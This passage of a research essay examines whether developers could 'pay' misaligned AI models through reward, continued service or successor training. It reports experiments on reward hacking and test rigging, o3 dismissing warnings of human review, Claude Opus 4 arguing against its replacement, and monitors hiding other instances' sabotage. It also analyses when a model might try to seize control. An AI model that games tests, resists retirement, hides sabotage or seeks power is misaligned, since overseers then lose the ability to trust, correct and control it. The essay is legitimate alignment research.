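If the developer goes back to giving 0.6, the advantage becomes −0.4, and each update makes the sampled output less likely until the value model's estimate comes back down. These updates also cancel on average, so the model's usual way of working becomes neither more nor less common. Because the value model also takes the prompt as input, it can learn to predict 1 when the prompt states that every answer will get full reward, and 0.6 otherwise. A developer therefore couldn't keep the advantage positive by announcing and giving full reward only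 occasionally.

GRPO has no such delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the group mean as an estimate of the same quantity that a value model predicts. GRPO calculates a new mean for each group, so when every response in a group gets full marks, subtracting the mean leaves no training signal, even the first time.

### How often groups agree in practice

Researchers have studied groups with identical rewards because such groups waste computing power. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on school maths problems. The model gave four answers to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. In one run of 800 logged groups, all four answers were wrong in 54.75% of groups and right in another 14.5%, so more than two-thirds of the groups gave no signal.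 After 200 training steps, the model solved an average of 28.4% of the test problems, compared with 25.5% before training.

Bay and Yearick work out how often this should happen. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and answers it $G$ times, all the answers get the same mark with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At $p = 0.9$ and $G = 8$, the chance that all the answers get the same reward is about 43%. Applied to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B had solved each one, the same formula shows that 44% of groups would give no signal with eight answers per problem. With 64 answers the figure is still 17%, partly because the model had solved some problems every time and others never.

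With rewards of 0 and 1, the length of GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers. The update is largest when half of the answers are right, about a third smaller when seven of eight are, and zero when all of them are. In a simulated run with 6,000 one-weight models, the share of groups that gave no training signal rose towards 100% as the models learned to solve their problems. A model that gets uniformly high reward because it is good at its task therefore stops learning from that reward, as does a model whose developer gives high reward for every answer.

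### Which models have received a payment

Suppose a developer gives eight instances a reward of 1 each and runs GRPO on the result. A model that values a high number in the log, the grader's verdict, or the score under the grading rule gets everything it wants. But a model that values the number by which training multiplies the gradient gets 0. Under GRPO that number is the advantage, which is 0 when every reward equals the group's average.

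A model that values the reinforcement of its outputs receives nothing from uniformly high reward. This is true whether the developer keeps the updated weights or discards them, as in Mallen's example of Alex, because the reward contributes nothing to the update. A developer who had promised such a model "a training update with maximum reward" could literally keep the promise and still deny the model the reinforcement it values.

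A model that wants reinforcement would also have reason to turn down full marks for every answer, because under GRPO, wanting reinforcement is close to wanting to outscore the other answers. Its advantage is +2.65 if it scores 0.5 while the other seven answers score 0, but 0 if all eight score 1.

### Models that want to beat their siblings

Mallen describes this second motive in his account of fitness-seekers for Redwood Research. A zero-sum reward-seeker wants its reward to be high relative to what other attempts at the same or a similar prompt would get. He suggests that GRPO might select for such a model if the model found a way in one attempt to sabotage the others. If all eight answers in a group would have scored 1, an instance that broke the tests for the other seven would raise its own advantage from 0 to +2.65. Mallen thinks that methods with a value model might also select for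 hostility to attempts at similar prompts, because lower rewards for those attempts would lower the reward the value model predicts for this one.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the size of this pressure for the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by $\sigma$. They considered rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for giving an answer unlike the others. The average update then follows

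$$\text{own reward} - \frac{1}{G-1} \times \text{effect on the siblings' total reward}$$

In a group of eight, an output that lowers each of its seven siblings' rewards by 0.1 gets the same extra push as one that raises its own reward by 0.1. In a group of two, lowering the only sibling's reward has the same effect as raising its own by the same amount. Developers who let outputs affect each other's rewards generally want the whole group to do well, so the push to lower siblings' rewards is in the wrong direction.

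Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion survey questions, with two answers per question. Under GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When they changed the advantage to credit each answer with its effect on the whole group, the error fell to 0.08. The experiment shows that GRPO can favour outputs that gain at the group's expense, but it doesn't show that any model wants to win. Ordinary rewards depend only on the output itself, so training doesn't favour harming siblings unless an output can interfere with how the others are graded.

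If a model did want to outscore other attempts at the same prompt, full marks for everything would be worthless to it. Deployment often produces only one output per prompt, but an instance that believes the promise of full marks would expect any other attempt to have scored 1 too. The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, so a developer can't give all eight instances a positive advantage. One benefit, according to Mallen, is that such models might be less likely to collude, since one instance's gain is another's loss.

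### Ways to restore an update

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. Nie and colleagues replaced the group mean with an advantage of $2r - 1$, which gives every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. With four answers per problem, the model's average accuracy on the test problems was 73.8% with the fixed baseline and 28.4% with the group mean. With eight answers the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%. On a harder set of problems, also with eight answers, the fixed baseline did slightly worse than the group mean, 29.3% against 32.3%. The fixed baseline therefore produces an update from a group of identical rewards, but it isn't a general improvement.

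But those rewards depended on whether the answers were right. When all four answers were wrong, pushing the model away from them pushed it towards answers it hadn't tried, some of which were right. A guaranteed reward gives no information about which answers are right. If every output gets +1 whatever it contains, then, as in the first example, each update reinforces one output and the updates average to zero.

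A developer who applied all-positive updates to the deployed model might also make it more repetitive. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that training lowers the raw scores of outputs the model didn't produce when the advantages in a group add up to more than zero, but leaves those scores unchanged when the advantages add up to zero. In one experiment, they multiplied the advantages of right answers by ten while training a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Its answers became much less varied, and on two of the three benchmarks it did markedly worse than ordinary GRPO when the test allowed more than 16 attempts.

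Another remedy adds a low score for comparison. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) puts an invented reward of 0 into each group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Eight 1s and an invented 0 have a mean of 0.889 and a standard deviation of 0.314, so each of the eight real answers gets an advantage of about +0.35. No instance gets a negative advantage, because the 0 has no output behind it. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a similar use of invented rewards. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an invented maximum reward so that a model can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, but adding another 1 to eight 1s would leave every advantage at 0.

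An invented score of 0, like a fixed baseline, reinforces whatever the instances produced. A real bad answer also gives the update something to move away from. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO moves the weights away from the average wrong answer and towards the average right one. If the developer includes an answer that sabotages the task and scores it 0, the update favours the seven acceptable answers over sabotage, which the developer would want anyway. The bad answer should not come from an instance that was promised payment, because that instance's loss of 2.65 equals the combined gain of the other seven.

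The developer could also drop rewards and use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the transcript directly. *DeepSeekMath* compares training methods and shows that this one multiplies the gradient by 1 every time. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe GRPO as supervised fine-tuning with the advantage as a weight. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one transcript, with no grader, baseline or other answers to the same prompt, which suits deployment, where a model usually answers each prompt once. It makes that transcript more likely, including any mistakes in it. But if the developer trains on everything the model produces, without selecting, the updates again cancel on average.

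Whether any of these remedies amounts to payment depends on what the model wants reinforced. If each instance cares about its own output, the developer can run a supervised update for each task on a separate copy of the weights, and every instance gets what it wants. If the model wants its general way of behaving to become more common, something else has to become less common, and uniform reward can't cause that under any method. The developer would have to give lower reward to some behaviour the model sometimes shows.

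A zero-sum reward-seeker would get nothing from a fixed baseline or from supervised training, because neither changes how it ranks. It might value being in a group with a deliberately bad answer, if it regards that answer as a rival. A developer could easily arrange this, and could test for the preference by letting a model choose between a reward of 1 when the others in its group also get 1 and a reward of 0.9 when the others get 0.

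## Paying a model that values being selected

Giving every output the maximum reward is worthless to a model that wants to be reinforced, but a model that only wants to stay in use would have no objection, because the same weights still answer the same kinds of request the next day. Rewards of 0 would suit that model just as well, as long as the developer kept the weights running.

### How a disposition gains influence

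Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, propose the behavioral selection model to explain where such a want could come from. It treats an AI as a collection of dispositions, such as a habit of checking its work, a wish to please graders or a wish to help users. Each disposition causes some of the AI's actions. If those actions earn high reward, training strengthens that disposition. If they look bad in a pre-release test, the developer may retrain the AI or release a different version. Dispositions therefore gain or lose influence over deployed behaviour according to the actions they cause.

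In his account of fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, Mallen lists two other kinds of motive that could do just as well under this selection. A schemer wants something that influence in deployment makes possible, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training to get it. The other kind is a patchwork of ordinary drives that together produce the same conduct. Since all three do about equally well, selection alone doesn't determine which one a developer ends up with.

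Mallen thinks simplicity might favour fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer has to keep reasoning that it should do well only because this serves its long-term goal, and should stop if it doesn't. That reasoning might fade, since it never affects the schemer's behaviour in training. But the same argument counts against a model that wants influence by any means, because in reinforcement learning a high score is normally all it needs. Mallen replies that developers also watch training and run evaluations, so a model benefits from attending to what they notice. He admits that this reply applies equally to schemers.

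### Giving up reward to stay in use

An influence-seeker is a model that aims to have its own dispositions shape behaviour in deployment. It wants reward only as a means to that end, so it will accept a lower reward if that improves its chance of release.

Suppose that rigging the tests earns a reward of 1 and an honest repair earns 0.8. The company audits the model before release, has a 40% chance of discovering any rigging, and never releases a model it has caught. Otherwise, a model that scores 1 has a 90% chance of release, and a model that scores 0.8 has a 70% chance. Rigging gives a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of release, and the honest repair gives 70%. A reward-seeker would therefore rig the tests, but an influence-seeker would repair the bug because that makes its release more likely.

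Developers could produce influence-seekers by accident. If they notice a reward-seeker and select against it, the survivors may include models that pursue selection by safer routes. Training sometimes penalises the pursuit of extreme reward, for example through clipping. Mallen also thinks a schemer might forget why it wanted influence but keep wanting it. He considers influence-seekers about as plausible as reward-seekers, even if nobody selects against reward-seeking.

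*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contains a separate mathematical model, taken from evolutionary theory, in which selection also favours something other than the highest average reward. All copies of an agent follow the same policy, and in each generation they all face the same conditions. Suppose action A is correct 70% of the time and action B the other 30%. Each copy that chose correctly leaves two copies, and the rest leave none. Always choosing A gives the highest average reward, 0.7 per copy. But the first time B is correct, every copy disappears, so the chance of lasting ten generations is about 3%. If each copy instead chooses A with a probability of 70%, the average reward falls to 0.58, but a large population typically grows by about 9% per generation. Companies don't breed AI systems like this, but retiring a model does remove every copy at once.

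### What remains to be won after release

An influence-seeker in deployment already has what it was after. The developer chose its weights, and those weights shape every answer it gives. A payment has to be something that the developer can still give or withhold, and the release is in the past. Three things remain open:

- how long the model stays in service
- how much work it does, and how important that work is
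- whether the developer uses its transcripts to train a successor

Suppose the model values influence in proportion to the work it shapes. Then its prospects are worth roughly

$$V = \sum_t s_t\, w_t + k$$

where $s_t$ is the chance that it's still in service in month $t$, $w_t$ is the importance of the work it would do that month, and $k$ is whatever value it places on influencing its successor. Extending its service from 12 months to 18, with the same work, would add half as much again to the sum.

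Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a score of 1 is good news for the model only if it raises one of the quantities that do, as it would if the company kept its highest-scoring models in service for longer. If every answer scores 1, the model learns nothing from the score. If the developer truthfully says that nobody will use the score, the model can ignore it. A user's thumbs-up in a consumer chat might be worth more to the model than any logged score, because the company may train a later model on that conversation.

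Mallen expects influence-seekers to care about roughly the period over which selection operates, such as the current round of selection or the length of the deployment. Caring about influence decades from now would be more typical of a schemer. An ordinary influence-seeker might therefore put little value on a distant successor or on promises of service far in the future.

### Which forms are cheap

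Keeping a model in service costs money for as long as the service lasts. Anthropic regularly retires older models, and its *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that customers can no longer use. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number of models. The company promises instead to store the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, which it calls a small, low-cost step. But stored weights aren't in use, so an influence-seeker would value them only for the chance that somebody will run them again.

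Continued service is also a poor reward for an instance's good conduct, because all the instances share it. If developers would withdraw the whole model after catching one instance in sabotage, every other instance has a reason to hide the sabotage. Mallen raises this problem for models that monitor copies of themselves. A reward-seeking monitor gains little by protecting another instance, but an influence-seeking monitor may keep quiet to stay in service.

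Training a successor on the model's transcripts takes little extra effort if the developer was going to train one anyway. But it may be the most dangerous way to pay a misaligned model, since the successor could inherit the model's dispositions. Training a successor and never using it would avoid the danger but give an influence-seeker no influence. Not every influence-seeker would see a successor as itself, just as some reward-seekers care only about their own episode.

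Mallen thinks companies may well train on production use anyway, to correct sloppy work. In Redwood Research's account of the risks from fitness-seekers, he expects such training to make misbehaviour subtler without removing the motive. Selection would then continue throughout deployment, giving the model a daily chance to influence its own future behaviour. The developer would be paying it with that influence, whether or not anyone intended this.

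The risk and expense of giving a model more work depend on the work. Mallen's example of work with low risk and expense is helping other AIs review pull requests (proposed changes to a company's code). The other reviewers can catch the model's mistakes, and the company needs the reviewing done anyway. If that role would satisfy an influence-seeking model, developers could offer it in exchange for evidence of what the model wants.

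A model that wants the company's most important work is much harder to satisfy. Such work might include safety research or designing the next AI system, where sabotage could do the most damage and people have the most trouble checking results. It is also scarce, because a company can give a hundred models code to review but can't put all of them in charge of the same project. Mallen doubts that wanting such work is clearly ambitious enough to make a model want to disempower all of humanity. But he also expects continued selection against misaligned models to favour the ones that want the most important tasks, so the easier arrangement may not last.

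### Honest tests

Developers need to know whether a model is a reward-seeker or an influence-seeker before they choose a payment. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour to gain power, suggests making the model a genuine offer of reward for behaviour that would reveal its misalignment. A model that wants reward on the current episode should take the offer, while a schemer is much less likely to.

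Mallen describes a version called an honest test, in which developers truthfully tell the model about its situation and give it full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. The model will probably understand that misbehaving could stop its release. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum anyway. An influence-seeker should leave the reward alone, because accepting the offer could keep it from gaining influence.

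| Model | If it believes the offer | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward on this episode | Accepts | Probably declines |
| Wants influence in deployment | Declines, unless it expects release anyway | Declines |
| Wants long-term power | Usually declines | Declines |
| Wants to do what its developers intend | Probably declines | Probably declines |

Acceptance is therefore informative, but developers learn very little from a refusal. Even a pure reward-seeker may refuse, because it compares the offer with the reward it would otherwise get. Suppose it assigns probability $c$ to the developer keeping the promise, and a broken promise means a reward of 0. An offer of 1 then has an expected reward of $c$. A model that normally gets 0.8 accepts only if $c$ is above 0.8. If a developer has guaranteed it 0.99, it needs to be more than 99% sure. Giving a reward-seeker high reward makes it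 harder to identify by offering more.

The motives may also be less distinct than they appear in the table. Throughout training, high reward and survival went together. Mallen points out that a model that had always aimed at reward could be given an honest test, see that taking the reward would lead to its removal, and decline. The model might treat removal by a developer's decision the same as removal through low reward. By declining, it would be acting like an influence-seeker, even if nothing before the test had distinguished it from a reward-seeker.

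The closest thing to a real test on a frontier model was probably not intended as one. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, researchers gave snapshots of OpenAI's o3 a simple prompt hinting that an odd number would earn reward, although giving one would violate the user's instructions. A snapshot from late in the capabilities training often followed the hint, and sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning after any violation.

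One commenter took this as evidence against influence-seeking, because a model that wanted deployment wouldn't risk exposure for such a small reward. Another disagreed, because the model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that its developers secretly wanted it to take the hint, and it decided that the warning about human review was a bluff. It had also not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have consequences. It could have reasoned correctly that companies seldom retrain a model heavily over misbehaviour this minor. An influence-seeking model that believed this could take the reward and still expect to be released.

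### Offers that a model doesn't believe

The snapshot's suspicion would make most honest tests unreliable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls experiments that rely on claims in a prompt "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement, since models can distrust the claims. The paper's method, which trains models on invented documents, measures whether a model does what it thinks graders reward, but not why. A model that wants approval for its own sake could get the same result as one that wants approval to gain influence later.

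A model also has good reasons to doubt such offers. It can't easily rule out that the developers will interrupt the test as soon as it tries to take the reward, and then train against what it did. That training may just teach the model that such offers are false. Withdrawing every model that accepts causes a similar problem even without any deception, because it selects for models that don't believe the offers or that want to stay in use. Mallen thinks this effect could be substantial if developers check the results throughout training and keep adjusting the incentives.

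Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a reserved phrase, the "honesty string", that developers would include only in messages they guarantee to be true. Developers would announce the phrase publicly so that models learn about it from their training text, and would by default strip it from API requests so that outsiders couldn't use it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) also aims to let models trust a company's offers.

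These measures should make reward-seekers more willing to accept an honest test, but they won't have the same effect on influence-seekers. An influence-seeker has more reason to refuse the more firmly it believes that revealing itself could end its deployment. Developers would have to offer it influence and convince it that they would keep using a model that had just admitted to being misaligned. A promise of a limited role in code review would be more believable than a promise of the company's most important work.

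*Xodarap's Shortform* describes a programme that offered AI models a cash bounty for reporting their own misalignment. In one round, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reported any, and it asked for the money to go to MIRI, an AI safety research organisation. Since the payment was neither reward nor influence, the result is weak evidence about whether any of these models wanted either.

### After the near-term aim is met

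Mallen also worries that paid influence-seekers might not stay satisfied. Suppose one passes the developers' checks and enters deployment with no further training. It keeps working well so that nobody withdraws it, but it can't gain much more influence in the near future. If it also cares slightly about influence in the longer run, most of what it could still gain is there. It might then try to take control of the data centre, the company or the world so that nobody could ever replace it.

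Suppose a model values full near-term influence at 1 and longer-term influence at 0.05. It gets both if it seizes power and nothing if it tries and fails. If it cooperates, it gets near-term influence worth $n$, so it tries to seize power only if its chance of success is above $n / 1.05$.

| Near-term influence from cooperating ($n$) | Long-term share of what it could still gain | Chance of success needed |
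|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 94% |

The satisfied model in the second row has mostly long-term reasons to rebel, as Mallen fears, but it also has more to lose, so it needs a much better chance of success for rebelling to be worthwhile. The danger is greater if it can pursue its long-term aim with almost no risk, or if its near-term influence is about to end. When its remaining service is worth only 0.1, a 10% chance of success is enough.

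Anthropic has seen behaviour that resembles this last case. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to misaligned behaviour when the scenario offered none. Still, a model may be averse to retirement without wanting influence, since models also learn from human writing about death. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research lab Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models appear much more averse to retirement than newer ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If any of them do seek influence, they might also have learned not to complain about retirement.

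Mallen suggests giving influence-seekers controlled ways to keep gaining influence. Developers could continue to train them in deployment, or offer a "retirement package", in which a model gets to do what it likes with its weights in an isolated data centre. A model expecting this package would have something to lose even in its last month of service. But the package might be worth little to a model that wants to do the work in deployment, because its copies in the isolated data centre would do no work for anyone outside.

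Anthropic has done something a little like this for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat app can still use the model, and others can request access through the API. When the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to publish the model's weekly essays there for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them. Opus 3 did nothing in return, so this was a gift, not a payment, and Anthropic hasn't promised the same to later models.

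Retirement also leaves the developer without the labour it wanted. Mallen concedes that his package only postpones the problem, because the developer still needs a useful AI and the next one might not accept an isolated data centre.

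## What experiments show about reward that trains nothing

Whether any of these payments would work depends on real models' preferences, which researchers have only begun to identify. Nobody seems to have paid a deployed model in reward for good conduct and then measured whether its conduct improved. The closest experiments each test one or two of the conditions for payment, usually whether a model values a reward or acts on the expectation of it.

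### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what models believe about their graders, because capable models tend to recognize when claims in a prompt are contrived. When a prompt said that a grader and users wanted different styles of code, GPT-5.5 took the contrast as a sign of a test and wrote code in the users' style. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles.

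A single new belief gave ambiguous results. One model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain way of writing Python. It concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other. One copy of the model read that the grader wants some feature $f$ and a rival party wants the opposite, and another copy read the reverse. They then compared how often each copy's code had the feature:

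$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{rival wants } f)$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the rival, and near 0 if neither affects its choice. The features were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so little else would influence that choice. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law.

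Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew across four snapshots of o3 during reinforcement learning whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. So o3 became more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four tests the researchers relied on most and mixed on the other two.

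One copy of each o3 snapshot learned from documents that the grader rewards finished work, and another learned that it rewards honesty. In the test where o3 could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the rates at which the two copies broke it differed by 16 percentage points for the early snapshot and 78 for the late one. The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished work, so nearly all the difference came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty.

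Two further checks suggest that the method measures something real. Redwood Research had trained two open models to rig tests, and Højmark and colleagues applied the method to both without knowing the details of the training. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to be the weaker case. The researchers also trained models to please one chosen party and could mostly identify that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

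These results support the condition that a model's expectation of reward can influence its choices. Late o3 also gave something up for the grader's approval, since it broke its word and went against what it had read about the leadership's wishes. But the results don't show that approval is worth anything to a model when no training follows, because a model that always acts as if it's in training would have behaved the same way. The documents described graders used in training, and one copy reasoned that it was in a ChatGPT environment "with RLVR training maybe" (RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check).

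Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of reward-seeking also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that uses approval to avoid modification or gain influence. For a developer offering payment, the difference matters as soon as the weights are fixed. A model that values approval for itself might accept a verdict that nobody trains on as payment, but one that uses approval to avoid modification gets nothing from such a verdict and has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can't affect it.

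### A persona that wants a score

*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* goes further by trying to make a model want reward and then satisfying that want. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 5.2 million tokens of invented text about an AI called PRISM-4, mixed with ordinary web pages. In this text, PRISM-4 mildly wants a score of 1 on each task, and its makers satisfy the want in deployment by fixing the score at 1.

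Next, as a warm start, the model trained on example answers that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 200 programming problems with faulty tests. In these answers, PRISM-4 reasons that its wish for a score is unsatisfied and rigs the tests. The model then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, in groups of eight, on 93 harder problems. Each had one test whose expected answer was off by one, so a correct program scored 0. The prompt listed every test, so the model could score 1 by writing the expected answers into its code. The prompt also included a statement that the model's wish was unsatisfied. At test time, on held-out problems, the prompt included a statement that the score would be 1 whatever the model did.

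The researchers compared this with inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked.

| Training | Rigged tests at test time |
|---|---|
| PRISM-4 documents and warm start | About 10% |
| PRISM-4 documents, no warm start | About 100% |
| Best general prompt asking for rigged tests | About 50% |
| Prompt that also named the exact trick | About 0% |

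The models in the last two rows had no special training before reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours PRISM-4, as the post notes. The evaluation also used only ten held-out problems.

The 10% may mean that the model wanted a 1, believed it had one, and stopped caring about the tests. But the model may only have learned to rig tests when the prompt calls it unsatisfied and to write honest code when the prompt calls it satisfied. Two details favour this second interpretation. The published example of a warm-start answer ends with PRISM-4 reflecting that it would write the clean version if it were already satisfied, and the invented documents make the same claim about its character. So although the warm start contained no examples of a satisfied PRISM-4 at work, the model had read what such an AI would do and could have imitated it without wanting anything.

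The unsatisfied model also rigged the tests on simple problems where the tests were correct. Honest code would have earned a 1 there too, so an AI that wanted both to get the score and to help its user should have written it. The researchers attribute the rigging to the warm start, in which every example rigs the tests, and say their model hasn't properly internalised the intended motives.

The warm start may also have left less to learn. After it, the model already rigged about 40% of problems when told it was unsatisfied, and almost none when told it was satisfied. Reinforcement learning then had to raise the first rate from 40% to 100% instead of from 0%, and a smaller change may spill over less into other prompts. This doesn't explain everything, since the researchers picked out six of their 95 runs in which the two rates didn't move together.

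One reader of the post suggested a control with two unrelated system prompts, one in training and the other at test time. If rigging falls just as much, the model has only learned to behave differently under different prompts. Another reader wanted a test prompt that differs from the training prompt by a few words, such as a 0 changed to a 1. An even more revealing test would keep the word "satisfied" but describe a scoring rule under which only passing the tests earns a 1. A model acting to get the score would rig the tests again, while one responding to the word wouldn't.

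Even on the more hopeful interpretation, this experiment tests a gift, because the model gets its 1 whatever it does. It helps show whether a model can value a score that nobody records, and whether just telling the model it has the score can satisfy it. It provides little evidence about ordinary training, since the model's desire for the score came from documents that the researchers wrote. With a default prompt, Llama didn't rig the tests in this environment even after many training steps. All the training problems were also broken, so the experiment couldn't measure whether a satisfied model works less hard.

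### Following a number on a screen

A model may respond more reliably to a reward it can see before it acts. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment that displays a payoff such as a balance or a score. The trained models chased the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even on kinds of tasks they hadn't seen in training. When the researchers changed what the display rewarded, the models pursued the new target. Models that never saw the display during training stayed honest.

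The training tasks were harmless and involved only money. Yet the trained model, which otherwise always took the safe action, switched to an unsafe one when a dashboard rewarded it for doing so. When the researchers hid the dashboard, the model went back to the safe action. The effect held for models of different sizes and families.

This is better evidence that a model tracks what a number rewards than the PRISM-4 result is, because the behaviour changed with the content of the display, not just with a familiar phrase. It also meets the condition that the recipient gives something up. But the model may have learned only to take the action with the highest displayed payoff. A score logged after the task and never displayed would not influence such a model. A developer might be able to pay it for safe conduct by displaying a payoff for that instead, but anyone else with access to the dashboard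 could pay it for other conduct in the same way.

An earlier experiment, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), put scores into the conversation itself. In its in-context reinforcement learning, a model sees the score of an attempt and tries again, with no change to its weights. The experiment found that this can make honest models game their rewards, so a score can change behaviour just by appearing in the conversation. However, the model was told in its prompt that it was being trained and that a preference model computed its reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have pursued the same scores if it had known that nobody would train on them.

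### Promises of money

Economists have tested whether AI models do better work when promised cash for correct answers. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that experimenters use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting zeros in a grid. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. The models got 68.5% right with a neutral prompt, 68.1% when told there was no payment, and 68.6% when promised $0.50 per correct answer. They also got 68.6% right with each of two prompts that told them they were human participants, one with the promise of payment and one without.

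Each figure covers 3,680 answers, so the half-point difference between answers with and without the promise is about 18 answers. Differences for individual models on individual tasks were mostly within two answers out of 20 and showed no pattern, so the average does not appear to hide models that responded in opposite directions.

Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying a language model cannot adjust its effort, because every query triggers a fixed computation. That claim is too strong for models that can vary how long they reason before answering. The experiments gave such models little room to do this, because reasoning and answer together were capped at 2,048 tokens. Some tasks were also too easy for extra effort to matter. For example, every model added three numbers correctly every time.

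The experiment fails as a test of payment because nobody intended to pay, the models had no account to receive the money, and they had no particular reason to believe the offer or to want fifty cents. It does count against the idea that promising a reward works like an instruction to take more care, at least for short tasks with exact answers.

A model's reports about whether money motivates it may not predict how it performs. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B, a small open model, reported higher motivation before a task when it was offered money (85.0, compared with 81.0 without the offer). But its performance score was slightly lower with the offer (5.010, compared with 5.105), and so was the motivation it reported afterwards.

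A deployed model may have a more natural stake in continued use than in money. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model that weighed the harm of overcharging a customer against the prospect of being taken out of service and being unable to help future users.

### Looking for a price

Mallen's satiation proposal for Redwood Research infers how much a model wants something from its choices instead of asking it. Developers let the model choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble with, say, a 99% chance of the best outcome that takes few resources to provide and a 1% chance of the neutral one. The guaranteed reward stands for cooperation and the gamble for an attempt to take control. Developers adjust the guaranteed reward until the model has no clear preference.

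Suppose the neutral outcome is a reward of 0.6 and the best cheap outcome is a reward of 1. The gamble is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996 on average. A model that values reward in proportion to its size would refuse a sure 0.95 and become indifferent at 0.996. A model that dislikes risk would accept a smaller sure reward. Since models don't choose the same way every time, the developer has to look for the payment at which the model picks each offer about half the time. Even with 100 trials, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. For the offers to be honest, the developer would also have to deliver the outcome of each trial, which is easy if the payment is a logged number.

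Indifference can also mean that the model doesn't care about any of the outcomes. A model that values reward only when training follows might pick between the two offers at random, whatever the size of the sure payment, and the developer could mistake this for evidence that the model values the offers equally. The comparison can't rule this out, because the neutral outcome comes up in only one gamble in a hundred. Developers would also need to have the model choose between the sure payment and the neutral outcome, to see whether it clearly prefers the payment and what it will give up to get it.

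Mallen also warns that a model may treat the experimenter's artificial lottery differently from uncertainty about its own abilities. A model that accepts fair odds in the lottery could still be overconfident about its chances of seizing control. A model may also disbelieve the offers, or hide what it wants because it expects developers to disapprove.

Mallen's two trials with Claude Opus 4.6 used this method through the chat interface, after the model had read a draft of his proposal. In the first, the model could choose either the $50 donation, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, up to $50. It chose the sure offer, explaining that this seemed the right thing to do and that it wasn't confident it had stable preferences. Mallen later noticed that the sure offer could never be the worse one, so the choice gave no evidence of the model's price.

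For the second trial he raised the limit on the gamble to $60. A model choosing only by the size of the donation would then have compared an average of $54 with $55, or with $50 if it missed the bonus, so the test was close to fair. The model turned down both offers. It wrote that naming a charity would only be "pattern-matching" on what a helpful AI would say, and that its honest answer was closer to "don't satiate me, let me do the task".

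Mallen doesn't know how far to trust these replies. The summary of the model's reasoning in the second trial includes the thought that it isn't "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". He takes this as a sign that the model saw such wants as unwelcome, and the draft it had just read was about them. Neither trial offered reward, which Mallen had no way to give through a chat window. The trials tested whether Claude would admit to any want that was easy to satisfy, and it admitted to none.

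The first trial also shows how delivery can go wrong. In the published transcript, the model picks the Against Malaria Foundation, but Mallen reports giving the $55 to GiveDirectly. Unless the post contains an error, the money went to a charity the model didn't choose, which would have been a broken promise if Claude had cared about malaria nets in particular.

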